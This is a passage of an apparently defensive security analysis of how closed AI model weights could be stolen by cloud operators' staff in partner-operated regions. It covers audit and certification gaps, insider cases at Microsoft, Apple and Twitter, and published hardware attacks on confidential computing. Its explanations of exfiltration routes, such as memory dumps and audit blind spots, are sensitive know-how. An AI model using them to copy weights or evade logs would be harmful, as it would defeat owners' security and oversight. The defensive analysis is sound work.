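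**Serving customers.** Under BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, remote use of software is not an export if the customer doesn't receive the technology or the source code. The June letter treated remote use of Anthropic's models as an export. Since Lutnick withdrew the letter without settling the question, the older opinions are probably still the better guide. When Mayer Brown wrote, Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought BIS lacked it.

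So the developer in this case exports its weights when it loads them, but the published rules don't require a licence. A private letter could immediately impose that requirement on a single company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department has regularly sent such letters to chip exporters and doesn't make them public. Another developer could already be subject to one without its operating partner knowing.

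If the case were set in Abu Dhabi instead, the rules for the chips would change more than the rules for the weights. The company receiving the chips would have to be on the approved list or get a licence. A Chinese-owned operator would need a licence for the chips wherever its data center was, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May.

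### Duties on paper and inspections that took place

An operator's written agreement to accept inspections is useful because it lets officials in if they become suspicious, but it doesn't mean that anyone has visited. The 2024 programme provided for on-site reviews "as necessary", and there seem to be no published results from any review of how a foreign operator's administrators handled weights. The twice-yearly reports came from the operators themselves.

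BIS also has limited capacity to check. It keeps export control officers in the UAE, but they cover all sensitive American goods, from missile parts to chips. In the same week that G42 received its licence-free access, the agency's chief said that enforcement is understaffed, according to a headline in The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department's National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026). BIS expects the July rule to save it about 50 licence applications a year, each of which would have been a chance to ask questions or set conditions.

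Inspectors might also look for the wrong thing, since counting chips in a data hall can't reveal whether someone has copied the model weights. They would need the operator's access and network records, and someone who could interpret them.

No published American rule currently requires this kind of inspection for weights. A developer that wants one has to write it into the contract, naming who may inspect, how often and which logs they can take away. It should also ask a local lawyer whether the operator may legally show those inspectors everything.

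## What audits and certifications check about the operator

Many cloud operators pay outside auditors to examine them every year, so audits are the most regular outside check on the administrators who could reach a developer's weights. But the main schemes concern customers' data in general, and none mentions model weights.

### How an audit works

American technology companies commonly use a SOC 2 report, one of a family of reports that the accountants' institute AICPA introduced around 2011. The cloud company chooses and pays an accounting firm to do the audit. The company's managers describe their system and its controls, and the auditor tests the controls against AICPA's security criteria. The company can add other subjects, such as confidentiality.

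A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single day. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. A developer should ask for Type 2, because a Type 1 report doesn't show whether administrators follow the controls.

Companies normally show a SOC 2 report only to customers and serious prospects, under a confidentiality agreement. The public may get a SOC 3 report, which leaves out the detailed test results. A developer that rents servers in a region should be able to get the SOC 2 report. If the vendor sells the model as its own service, the developer may have to ask the vendor for the report.

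Auditors usually test samples. Suppose administrators opened 4,000 sessions on a region's servers last year, each requiring a colleague's approval, and the auditor checks 25. If staff skipped the approval in 10% of sessions, the auditor has about a 93% chance of finding at least one case. If they skipped it in 1%, the chance is 22%. If one administrator skipped it once, to copy a model's weights, the chance is 0.6%.

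Sampling can therefore expose a team that routinely ignores a rule, but it will almost certainly miss a single theft. The operator also supplies the list of sessions that the auditor samples from, so the auditor can't pick a session that an administrator has deleted from the log.

### How an operating partner can fall outside the report

Cloud companies often rely on subcontractors for part of their service, and a SOC 2 report can handle this in two ways. In an inclusive report, the auditor tests the controls at both companies and gives an opinion on both, as Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* explains. In a carve-out report, the auditor leaves the subcontractor out. According to Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*, the company must still describe what the subcontractor does and which types of controls it expects the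 subcontractor to have.

The audited company's managers make this choice, according to AICPA text published by the US Department of Labor (2022). Inclusive reports are uncommon, according to Lorraine's *Complementary Subservice Organization Controls*, a guide for companies preparing for an audit. They are presumably harder to arrange, since the subcontractor has to let in another company's auditor.

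A developer planning to put weights in a partner-operated region may want to know whether a second person must approve every session that the partner's administrators open on the region's servers.

1. The vendor sends its SOC 2 report, which carves out the partner. The auditor tested the vendor's approval software and found that it worked. The report lists an assumption that the partner restricts and reviews its administrators' access.
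2. The developer asks for the partner's own report. Schellman, an audit firm, suggests checking whether the subcontractor has such a report, and whether its auditor noted any exceptions.
3. The partner's report carves out the vendor. The auditor tested whether the partner vets new staff and closes the accounts of people who leave. The report lists the approval system as the vendor's responsibility, because the vendor wrote the software.

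Both reports are accurate and neither contains a bad result, but no auditor has checked who at the partner can approve a request or whether an administrator there can switch off the approval system.

The developer could also be responsible for part of the gap. Compass IT Compliance says both kinds of report list controls that customers are supposed to carry out. If the partner's report assumes that customers review their own access logs, and the developer never reads that page, nobody reviews the logs.

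An inclusive report would help if it covered the whole approval process, from the software to the people using it. The AICPA has a separate cybersecurity examination, in which managers are responsible for every control in their company's security programme, even those a third party performs. But a vendor might argue that a licensee such as 21Vianet, which sells the service under its own contracts, isn't part of the vendor's programme.

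### What SecNumCloud requires of administrators

The French SecNumCloud qualification makes this kind of gap less likely. Version 3.2 of ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022) requires a provider to list every third party that helps run the service, including subcontractors' subcontractors. The provider's contracts with these third parties must let assessors check that they also meet the standard. In a partner-operated region the partner is the provider, so its administrators are among the first people the assessors examine.

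The main rules for these administrators are:

- Staff with high privileges need a stricter background check. ANSSI counts people as having high privileges if they can raise access rights, act without leaving technical traces, or disable or alter the traces.
- These employees' contracts must include a commitment that refers to the law on trade secrets and intellectual property.
- Staff must administer and monitor the service from inside the EU. This rule concerns their location, not their nationality.
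- Administrators must use dedicated, hardened workstations for administration and nothing else. They can work away from the office if the workstation has full disk encryption and an encrypted connection that they can't turn off.
- Each administrator needs a named account, and the provider must be able to list everyone with access to a given machine.

The definition of high privileges means that some administrators in a qualified cloud may be able to work without leaving a record. ANSSI's rules call for more careful vetting of these people but don't ban such powers.

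The support rules resemble those of the German data trustee. If an engineer needs to see a customer's data to fix a fault, the customer must explicitly consent and the engineer must have passed the stricter check. The provider must log the work and withdraw access afterwards. If the engineer is outside the EU, a vetted person must also watch live and be able to block any action.

The rules for remote infrastructure maintenance are looser. The provider must still log the work and withdraw access, but it doesn't need the customer's consent, and a vetted engineer can work without a live supervisor. An administrator could therefore presumably service a machine running a developer's model without the developer knowing.

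Logs must go to separate central servers and stay available for at least six months. The provider must respond to alarms from its monitoring system at least once a day and review the entry log for the server halls at least once a month. It must also have sensors at every connection to outside networks, which could detect a large file leaving the region if someone has configured them to.

Employees and subcontractors must report problems to the provider. The provider decides whether the event counts as a security incident, using a scale it shares with the customer, and must tell affected customers without delay. This process should work well for an outside attack but is less reassuring if the suspect is one of the provider's own managers.

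### What SecNumCloud's auditors look at

Assessors use a grid of minimum checks for each requirement, according to *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards*, by the certification body LSTI. Once qualified, the provider must run a three-year audit programme and hire an ANSSI-approved security firm to carry out at least one audit a year. Thales also describes a comprehensive review every three years, when the qualification expires.

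The programme's auditors check the configuration of a sample of the infrastructure, and the sample must include every type of equipment and server. This is a sensible way to find badly configured machines, but like any sample, it can miss something one administrator does on a single night.

The programme must also include a penetration test, in which testers try to break in through the administrative interfaces that face a public network. But the standard forbids the provider from exposing its own administrators' interfaces to a public network, so the mandatory test doesn't cover the tools those administrators use every day. It simulates an attack from the internet and doesn't examine what a dishonest employee could do. Further tests are optional.

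ANSSI warns that its SecNumCloud standard offers no strong technical guarantee against access by the provider, only contractual commitments. Customers who want technical protection from the provider need to encrypt their data and keep control of the encryption.

This advice works for weights in storage but not for a running model, which a developer would need confidential computing to protect. SecNumCloud doesn't require providers to offer confidential computing.

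### The status of S3NS and Bleu

ANSSI qualified S3NS's cloud service on December 17, 2025. The agency's *Décision de qualification d'un service* (2025) is valid for three years and confirms that the service offers protection from non-European law. It covers infrastructure, platform and container services, which Thales says include more than twenty products. The decision refers to assessment reports but doesn't reproduce their findings, so a developer can't learn from it, for example, how many of S3NS's administrators have high privileges.

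The developer should also check that the qualification covers the service that would hold its weights, because a qualified provider can also sell unqualified services as long as it doesn't advertise them as qualified. If S3NS added managed AI services and began hosting a closed frontier model, this might count as a major change, which would require an independent review of the architecture, the organisation and the physical security.

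Bleu is further behind. It reached the first milestone after ANSSI accepted its application, according to Converge Digest. Cloud Temple's *The SecNumCloud standard* describes this milestone as acceptance of the assessment plan, so reaching it doesn't mean Bleu has passed any tests. ActuIA's *Orange Business obtains SecNumCloud security visa for its Cloud Avenue SecNum offering* gave the first half of 2026 as the expected qualification date. An assessment by Abilian, a French software company, still listed Bleu at the first milestone as of June 2026, though it may have qualified since then.

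Orange's business division has begun moving 70% of its IT infrastructure to Bleu without waiting for the result, Converge Digest reports, though it is keeping its most sensitive systems on another cloud. Orange co-founded Bleu, so this is weak evidence of what an independent customer would do.

### The European Commission's sovereignty levels

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* rates how much a cloud depends on companies and governments outside the EU. It defines five levels, from SEAL-0 for a service under exclusive foreign control to SEAL-4 for one under complete EU control. A cloud gets a level for each of eight objectives, such as legal exposure, operations and supply chain, and its overall level is the lowest of the eight.

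The requirements for staff and logs become stricter at each step:

- At SEAL-2, local staff operate the service but may need expertise from outside the EU. Logs must be available.
- At SEAL-3, the expertise must be available in Europe, and the provider must record logs in the EU in real time.
- At SEAL-4, staff need security clearances, nobody can alter the logs, and European teams carry out the audits.

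The Commission judged the bidders for its own cloud contract on their answers, supporting documents and public information. It says checking these self-declarations took significant effort. A SEAL level is therefore weaker evidence about administrators than a SecNumCloud qualification, which involves outside assessors and yearly audits.

In April 2026 the European Commission announced the four winners of its sovereign cloud contract. Three of them reached SEAL-3: the German company STACKIT, the French company Scaleway, and a partnership of Post Telecom, OVHcloud and CleverCloud. The fourth, a group led by the Belgian telecom company Proximus, uses S3NS and reached SEAL-2, the minimum required. EU institutions can spend up to €180 million with the four over six years, according to The Next Web's *EU awards its €180 million sovereign cloud contract to four European providers* (2026).

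Under the Commission's definition, a SEAL-2 service still has material dependencies on non-EU companies, and S3NS depends on Google for its software. The lower level doesn't mean that S3NS's administrators are less trustworthy than Scaleway's.

The Commission also said that customers of a SEAL-2 service don't need extra technical measures to protect their data. It was discussing compliance with EU law, so this probably doesn't conflict with ANSSI's advice to encrypt, because ANSSI was warning about the provider's own access.

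Under the framework, a provider's rating depends partly on how European its AI models are, and SEAL-3 calls for AI designed in the EU. Hosting a model from an American developer such as OpenAI could therefore lower a provider's rating, however well the provider guarded the weights.

### CISPE's objection

CISPE, a trade association of European cloud providers, warned before the award that the framework could let American technology qualify as sovereign. One of the critics' main complaints, The Next Web reports, is that legal jurisdiction makes up only 10% of the sovereignty score, so a rich foreign company could score poorly on jurisdiction and make up the points elsewhere. CISPE also found the framework loosely worded, according to Techstrong IT's *European Commission awards new sovereign cloud contracts to mostly EU clouds*.

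The score only ranks bids that have already reached the minimum SEAL level in every objective, including the legal one, so the complaint about the 10% is weaker than it looks. The legal requirement for SEAL-2 is a better target for criticism. It requires isolation through separate legal entities and limited exposure to export controls, which leaves much open to dispute. CISPE's members also compete with Google and Microsoft, so they would gain from a stricter rule.

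S3NS doesn't seem to have answered CISPE directly, but its general defence is that it runs the cloud independently of Google. Its partner Proximus promises "minimal dependency on non-European actors". That description is generous, given that the Commission placed the service at SEAL-2. The Commission defended the result, saying that non-European technology can meet the minimum if a strict framework governs its operation.

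Even if CISPE won the argument, developers would get no extra protection from the European operator.

### 21Vianet's certificates

Microsoft's *Azure in China datacenters* has a long list of certificates and reports for the cloud that 21Vianet runs. They cover quite different things:

| Certificate or report | What it covers |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 20000 | Management of IT services, such as dealing with faults and changes |
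| ISO/IEC 27001 | A management system for finding and reducing risks to information |
| ISO/IEC 27018 | Protection of personal data in public clouds |
| DJCP | China's graded security scheme for information systems |
| Trusted Cloud Service | A Chinese assessment of the quality and reliability of cloud services |
| GB 18030 | Encoding of Chinese characters |
| SOC 1 | Controls that affect customers' financial reporting |
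| SOC 2 | Security and possibly other subjects, such as confidentiality |
| SOC 3 | A public summary of the SOC 2 subjects |

GB 18030 has nothing to do with administrators, and SOC 1 and ISO 20000 have little to do with them. ISO 27018 protects personal data in the cloud, so it would do little to protect a file of weights.

ISO 27001 is more relevant because it requires a company to assess its risks and manage access to information. But the company itself assesses the risks and chooses controls to match. 21Vianet could hold the certificate with fairly modest limits on its own administrators if it judged the risk from them to be low and the auditor found this reasonable.

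The Chinese government is more involved in DJCP. Its assessors check whether 21Vianet meets the state's security requirements. They have no obvious reason to protect an American developer from a Chinese intelligence agency.

The SOC 2 report is the one to ask for. Microsoft's list doesn't give the report's period, its auditor or its treatment of subcontractors. Because 21Vianet sells the service, the report may exclude Microsoft as a subcontractor. Microsoft's updates and support engineers would then go untested, but the audit would still cover 21Vianet's administrators, which is better for a developer worried about the operator than the reverse. The report could also fill some of the gaps in 21Vianet's public documents, such as whether its administrators have standing access to customers' machines.

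### Whether anyone tests for the theft of weights

None of these schemes appears to require testing whether an operator's staff could steal another company's weights. Some of their ordinary controls would make theft harder, especially background checks, named accounts and separate log servers. But SecNumCloud aims to protect data whose loss would have a significant consequence for the customer, which is a much broader aim than the draft SL5 standard's specific focus on weights.

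The schemes also don't let a developer continuously monitor the operator's activity. A theft could take minutes, far less than the year between audits.

SecNumCloud comes closest, because a provider must give a customer, on request, all logged events that concern that customer. A developer that asked every week would learn of a suspicious session within days, provided the provider agreed that the session concerned the developer. If an administrator copied the disk underneath a rented server, the copying might appear only in the infrastructure's own logs, which the provider could decide do not concern the customer. If the vendor is the customer, the developer has no right to request the logs.

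The Commission's framework goes further on one point, because its criteria include whether customers or EU authorities can directly oversee logs, alerts and monitoring. If an operator gave a developer this access, the developer could watch sessions as they happened, but would still miss anything an administrator did without leaving traces.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, examines seven American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power and health care. It outlines a government-run regime for high-risk AI developers, with in-person inspections, quarterly risk reports, whistleblower protection and penetration tests by independent government teams. The regime would aim to defend against other states, so it would suit model weights better than a general cloud audit does.

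But its duties would fall on the developer. An American agency could order OpenAI to secure its models, but it would have no obvious authority to send testers into a German or Emirati operator's building without the operator's permission.

A developer with enough bargaining power could ask for a more direct test before sending any real weights. The operator would give a tester an ordinary administrator's account and put a dummy file the same size as the weights on a server in the region. The tester would try to get the file out of the building, and the developer would learn how long it took and whether anybody noticed.

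## Investigations of supervised access and recruited insiders

Reporters and prosecutors have sometimes uncovered how staff use their access in practice, which audits and operating documents tend to miss. An outside firm assessed Microsoft's US Defense Department cloud every year, but senior Pentagon officials learned from journalists that engineers in China were helping to maintain it. The best-known cases involve government files, iCloud accounts and Twitter users' personal details rather than model weights, but an insider could reach weights in much the same ways.

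### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported that Microsoft had used foreign engineers, including some in China, to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems for nearly a decade. The systems held unclassified but highly sensitive data, some of which directly supported military operations. Only US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents could handle such data, so Microsoft paired the engineers with "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances. A repair went like this:

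1. An engineer in China files an online ticket to take on a job, such as updating a firewall.
2. An escort in the United States picks up the ticket, and the two meet on Microsoft Teams.
3. The engineer briefly describes the job and sends the commands.
4. The escort pastes the commands into the government's system, with limited inspection.

Microsoft could say it complied with the rule because the engineer never touched the system directly. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who dealt with the government, said officials had suggested hiring US citizens to do the maintenance themselves. Crowley thought this would cost too much and called escorts "the path of least resistance".

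Insight Global, a contractor that supplied the escorts, advertised the job in January 2025 at $18 to $28 an hour. Applicants needed a "secret" security clearance, but technical skills were only "nice to have". The company's roughly 50 escorts handled hundreds of sessions a month with engineers in China. One escort told ProPublica that they had to trust the engineers because "we really can't tell" whether the work was malicious.

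Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the escort system, agreed that an escort would have no idea if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something harmful. He added that the engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

ProPublica had good evidence that the scheme existed. In a later podcast, ProPublica said its reporter Renee Dudley first heard about it from a source at Microsoft. Dudley then found a former contractor, Tom Schiller, who had complained to the government about digital escorts but also believed that Microsoft was collaborating with the Chinese Communist Party. Dudley and a colleague found other evidence of the scheme: the job advertisement, more than 100 LinkedIn profiles, and Microsoft patents on escorting that named the inventors. Microsoft eventually confirmed the arrangement.

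There is less evidence about the escorts' skills, because only one serving escort described the training. But a project manager involved in hiring the first escorts had the same worry, and Erickson's admission is convincing because he otherwise defended the scheme.

### Microsoft's defence

Microsoft said escorts were trained to protect sensitive data and that an internal process called Lockbox checked whether requests were safe. It also mentioned automated code reviews. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the scheme, said audit logs could alert Microsoft or the government to problems and that the remaining risk was minimal.

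These measures probably made a crude attack harder. However, Microsoft declined to explain how Lockbox works, so it is unclear whether its reviewers saw the commands or only the reason for the session. If they saw only the reason, a reviewer could approve a request to "repair the storage server" without checking the commands the engineer later sent to the escort.

The escort who spoke to ProPublica thought someone would certainly catch a malicious update, but perhaps not before it did damage. A security team that detects a hidden program late can still remove it from a government network, but late detection helps an AI developer much less if its weights have already been stolen.

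### What the Pentagon was told

Microsoft said it had disclosed the escorts and that the government had approved them. In August 2025 ProPublica obtained the security plan that Microsoft had submitted that February. A few paragraphs about two-thirds of the way through the 125-page plan explain that a screened operator escorts any "non-screened personnel" who request access. The plan doesn't mention that these people could be foreigners working abroad, or that the escorts could be contractors from a staffing company.

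The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the Pentagon's IT agency, reviewed and accepted the plan. When ProPublica later asked about digital escorts, a DISA spokesperson contacted more than three dozen colleagues and found none who knew about them. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department, called it a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor".

Kratos, the outside assessor that Microsoft hired and paid, didn't prevent this. Microsoft said it had shown Kratos the escort process but hadn't shown it directly to federal officials. Kratos wouldn't say whether its assessors knew that unscreened staff could include foreign workers. It denied a former Microsoft employee's accusation that clients were paying for the outcome they wanted.

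The government had similar trouble with another Microsoft product, GCC High, a set of office services for sensitive data. ProPublica reported in March 2026 that reviewers at FedRAMP, the federal programme that vets cloud services, spent 480 hours and held 18 technical sessions without getting the diagrams they wanted of how data moved and where Microsoft encrypted it. A former reviewer said that Kratos and another assessor had privately admitted that they couldn't get enough information either. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it couldn't fully vet, and Microsoft blames the lack of a standard for the diagrams.

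FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway in December 2024, largely because agencies were already using it. According to a Justice Department employee, officials there later learned from ProPublica's reporting that engineers in China had serviced it. Microsoft acknowledges that its written plan for the department didn't mention foreign engineers, but says it told Justice officials about them before 2020.

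The US government is one of Microsoft's largest customers, yet it didn't clearly know who was maintaining its systems. A model developer negotiating with an operating partner may have less bargaining power. The developer should ask for the employer, location and privileges of everyone in a support session, because a phrase like "screened personnel" can cover almost any arrangement. It should settle this before sending the weights, since leaving a region is hard once a customer depends on it.

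### The Pentagon's response

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department systems within days of the first article. It had used a similar arrangement at parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments, and suggested it would stop using engineers in China there too. Amazon and Oracle told ProPublica that they didn't use staff in China for federal customers, and Google said it had no escort programme.

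In August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal letter of concern to Microsoft over a "breach of trust". As ProPublica notes, this was milder than a "cure notice", which could have led to the termination of contracts. According to the Department of Defense's *Pentagon Halts Chinese Coders Affecting DOD Cloud Systems*, an outside auditor would also examine the code that Chinese nationals had submitted, at no cost to taxpayers, and the department's own experts would investigate whether anyone had harmed its cloud systems.

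New security requirements followed in September. They ban staff in adversarial countries from the work and, ProPublica reports, require escorts to be technically qualified in any system they let an engineer into. Logs must identify both the escort and the engineer, give their countries of origin, and record the commands and changed settings. Naming both people fixes a weakness in logs that record only the user's account, which could attribute a Chinese engineer's commands to an American contractor if the escort types everything.

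The US standards agency NIST already recommended technically qualified escorts for maintenance on government premises. Microsoft's scheme copied the use of escorts but didn't ensure that they had the necessary skills.

In December 2025, Congress put the ban into law for people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. ProPublica reports that the law also requires the defense secretary to brief congressional committees, first by June 1, 2026, and then annually for three years. Engineers in other countries can apparently still take part under supervision.

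There is still no public finding on whether any engineer in China abused the access. The department was investigating as of March 2026, and ProPublica said in its podcast that July that the Pentagon couldn't comment on whether the inquiry had found anything. Even with full access to Microsoft's records, investigators may struggle to settle the question, because they have to work out what years of commands were meant to do.

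### Escorts in a partner-operated region

An escort who doesn't understand an engineer's work can record it but can't really check it. This matters for any region where a local partner watches the technology vendor's engineers, as T-Systems did in Germany, because the vendor joins a session only when the partner's own staff are stuck.

Suppose a server running a closed model in such a region keeps crashing. An engineer from the vendor asks the local escort to save the contents of the server's memory to a file and upload it for analysis. This is an ordinary request, but the file could contain readable weights unless the hardware protects the memory. An escort who mainly looks out for passwords or customers' names would see nothing wrong.

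A developer could send its own staff to watch the partner's administrators, but those staff might also know too little about the cloud platform to supervise the work. OpenAI's engineers presumably know how their model server works, but they may not know Azure's control plane well enough to notice an unusual change to a storage policy. The vendor's engineers would be better at spotting one, but the developer would then depend on a company with its own access and commercial interests in the region.

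The Pentagon's new rules would be a good starting point for a contract, but qualified escorts are expensive and a large region needs constant repairs. It would be cheaper for experts from the developer and the vendor to approve a list of standard repair commands in advance. The escort would only need to check that a command was on the list, and would refer anything else to an expert. The system could also block all large uploads from servers that hold weights, whatever the reason given. Some thefts could still succeed, but security wouldn't depend on an $18-an-hour contractor recognising malicious code.

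### Apple's iCloud partner in China

Apple's arrangement in China is more like a partner-operated region because a local company manages the machines. According to Fortune (2021), Apple began storing Chinese customers' iCloud data in China after a cybersecurity law took effect there in 2017. The data includes emails, photos, contacts and locations. The Guizhou provincial government owns Apple's partner, Guizhou-Cloud Big Data (GCBD). Apple gave GCBD legal ownership of the customers' data, according to a New York Times passage quoted by China Digital Times.

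The New York Times investigated this arrangement in May 2021, using internal Apple documents, court filings, and interviews with 17 current and former Apple employees and four security experts. The article, which Business Standard republished, reports that Chinese state employees physically managed the computers, that Apple kept the encryption keys in the same data centers as the data, and that Apple gave up the encryption technology it used elsewhere because China wouldn't allow it.

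Apple normally kept keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices for storing and using them. China refused to certify the modules made by Thales, the French company that now controls S3NS, so Apple reportedly built its own, according to The Hacker News (2021), a cybersecurity news site.

Apple disputed the conclusion that its customers were less secure, saying it had "never compromised" the security of users or their data in China (MacRumors, *Apple's Security Compromises in China Outlined in New Report*, 2021). Apple also said it still controlled the keys and that its Chinese data center used the most advanced encryption available. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security researcher who reviewed the documents, was convinced that the Chinese authorities would be able to break into the servers.

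Apple and the reporters could both be right about the keys. Apple might control the software that decides when a module may use a key, while GCBD's employees physically possess the module. Apple's control would then depend on how well the module resists people who can work on it undisturbed for months. A developer that keeps its decryption keys inside a partner's building would be in the same position.

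There was no evidence that the Chinese government had used the keys to get customers' data, but it could also request the data from Apple. The Hacker News reports that after the law passed, Apple provided the contents of an unspecified number of iCloud accounts in nine cases and challenged three requests. Because GCBD legally owns the data, the authorities could presumably demand it from GCBD instead, and Apple might then be unable to challenge the demand or even count it.

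Contracts for model weights should therefore state that the developer keeps ownership, even if the partner owns the machines. This would make it harder for the partner to argue legally that the file was its own to hand over, though it wouldn't physically prevent copying.

### Saudi Arabia's recruits at Twitter

Saudi Arabia got Twitter users' private data by recruiting the company's employees. The US Justice Department described the scheme in a criminal complaint it made public in November 2019.

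Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa. He met a Saudi official in London in December 2014, received a luxury watch, and soon looked up the email address and phone number behind an account that criticised the Saudi royal family. He also received at least $300,000.

Ali Alzabarah's job was closer to a cloud administrator's. As a site reliability engineer, he kept Twitter's systems running and had no need to see users' personal information. Yet prosecutors alleged that he accessed the data of more than 6,000 accounts between May and November 2015. Saudi law enforcement had sent Twitter emergency requests for information about at least 33 of them. The data he could see included email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which can help a government identify and find an anonymous critic.

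Twitter seems to have learned of this from an outside warning rather than its own monitoring. According to a 2018 New York Times report, Western intelligence officials told the company in late 2015 that the Saudis were grooming Alzabarah. Twitter questioned him that December, took his laptop and put him on leave. He flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. In August 2022 a jury in San Francisco convicted Abouammo of acting as a foreign agent, among other crimes, but Alzabarah has not been tried.

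A background check at hiring wouldn't reveal a recruitment that happens later, though proposals for protecting weights often include stricter staff vetting. Limits on access would have helped Twitter more. Twitter had many chances to notice Alzabarah, who allegedly looked up thousands of accounts over six months, but someone stealing weights might need to copy only one file in a single evening.

Twitter also had advantages that a developer in a partner-operated region might lack. It employed the suspect, owned the records of his activity, and was in a country whose government wanted to stop the scheme. If the host state recruited an operating partner's administrator, that state's intelligence services would have no reason to warn anyone. The partner might investigate honestly, but the host government could order it to stop.

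### Why the lack of known cases is weak evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, which would include theft through operating partners. This is only slightly reassuring about those partners, because there may have been almost no opportunities for such theft. No closed frontier model has been publicly confirmed in the partner-operated regions in China and Europe.

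A theft could also remain secret for years. Copying leaves the original file in place, so the developer would notice nothing unless it could see the region's logs. The partner might not notice either. If it did, it would have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and the law might forbid it to speak if its own government had ordered the copying. A developer that learned of the theft might not want to tell its investors and customers.

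Suppose a theft has a 10% chance of being noticed, and whoever notices it has a 50% chance of making it public. Each theft would then have a 5% chance of becoming public, and after five independent thefts there would still be about a 77% chance that the public had heard of none of them. These percentages are only illustrative, but the escort scheme involved many more people than a single theft would, and it ran for nearly a decade before the public learned of it.

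The lack of reported cases would be more informative if developers could see what happens in the region. A developer could receive the partner's access logs directly and place decoy files, which no legitimate job would open, among its weights. If the logs were complete and nobody opened a decoy for a year, the developer would have some evidence that nobody had looked for its weights. However, an administrator who could bypass the logs might also know which files were decoys.

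## Laboratory tests of hardware meant to keep the operator out

Escorts and logs work only if someone notices what a dishonest administrator is doing. Confidential computing is meant to keep the weights unreadable even to an administrator with full control of the server. Since 2025, researchers have broken this protection several times, mostly with cheap equipment. They usually attacked the protection of hosted data in general and extracted cryptographic keys rather than the weights of a large AI model, so conclusions about weights are partly inferred.

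### Why holding the keys is not enough

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) points out that encryption long covered data only in storage and while moving over a network. Data remained exposed while a program was using it, including model weights, which a model serving customers uses all day.

Suppose a developer keeps its root key in Virginia and rents ordinary servers in a partner-operated region. At 9:00 a server requests the key, and the developer releases it. By 9:20 the decrypted weights are in the server's memory, where they stay for weeks. At noon an administrator copies that memory. The developer's key log shows only the legitimate release at 9:00, and revoking the key does not affect the copy.

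### How confidential computing works

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a defence against this administrator in which a key service outside the operating partner's reach releases the key only after attestation. On NVIDIA's recent GPUs, the model's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the server's operating system never has. The processor and the GPU each sign a statement, and both signatures trace back to secrets inside the chips. Once the key service has checked both signatures, it releases the key to the virtual machine, which decrypts the weights and sends them over an encrypted link to the GPU. The GPU keeps them in a part of its memory that the rest of the server can't read.

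If all this works, the copy the administrator makes at noon contains only encrypted data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists model weights among the things this arrangement protects on the processor, on the links between chips and in GPU memory.

The weights still have to be readable inside the GPU, so hardware barriers have to stop anyone else from reading them there. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) notes that the memory sits in the same package as the GPU chip, and that probing it would be difficult and could easily destroy the chip.

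The processor is a weaker point. NVIDIA's GPU protection works only alongside an Intel or AMD processor that protects the virtual machine. Gu and colleagues warn that anyone who breaks into the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection.

In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues wrote that Microsoft was still working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential computing to everyday inference. It is therefore unclear whether the copies of GPT-5.2 in the UAE have this protection.

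### What the operator can still see and do

The operator can switch the server off at any time, because confidential computing does not guarantee that a service will stay available. This gives the operator power over the model's customers, but not a copy of the weights.

The operator can also observe some of the activity around the weights. Gu and colleagues tested NVIDIA's H100 and report in the slides for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that NVIDIA encrypts the content of certain commands to the GPU but not the data that organises them in a queue. AMD's *TDXRay* describes another team's tool that lets the host trace which parts of its memory a protected virtual machine is using. The tool works on Intel's technology, and AMD says it reveals no new weakness in AMD products. Such patterns are unlikely to reveal trillions of weights, but they could expose something short, such as the key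 that decrypts the weights, if the program handles it carelessly.

Large models need several linked GPUs. Kimi K3, for example, needs eight NVIDIA B300 chips. On B300 servers, the host manages the network between the GPUs. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a customer can't yet use attestation to check the program that manages this network or the routes it sets. NVIDIA encrypts the links, so a wrong route shouldn't expose the weights by itself, but the developer has to trust the operator's configuration.

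Outsiders also have trouble checking NVIDIA's design because most of it is secret. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct parts of it from patents and from messages they intercepted between components. A developer that uses confidential computing therefore relies less on the operating partner and more on the chip makers. That's probably a good trade for an American developer, since NVIDIA, Intel and AMD would lose far more than they gained by helping someone steal weights.

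### Four attacks on the processors

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, while Intel's older SGX protects individual programs. In 2025, researchers published three attacks on these technologies that use a small device fitted to the server's memory. KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham disclosed one of them, Battering RAM, in September. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* describe WireTap, a later attack by a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University.

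The Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers then extended their work to newer servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The researchers built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000 and say hobbyists could do the same.

The most important successor attack uses only software, so no one has to touch the server. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used it against Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. They call its final stage BadFuse.

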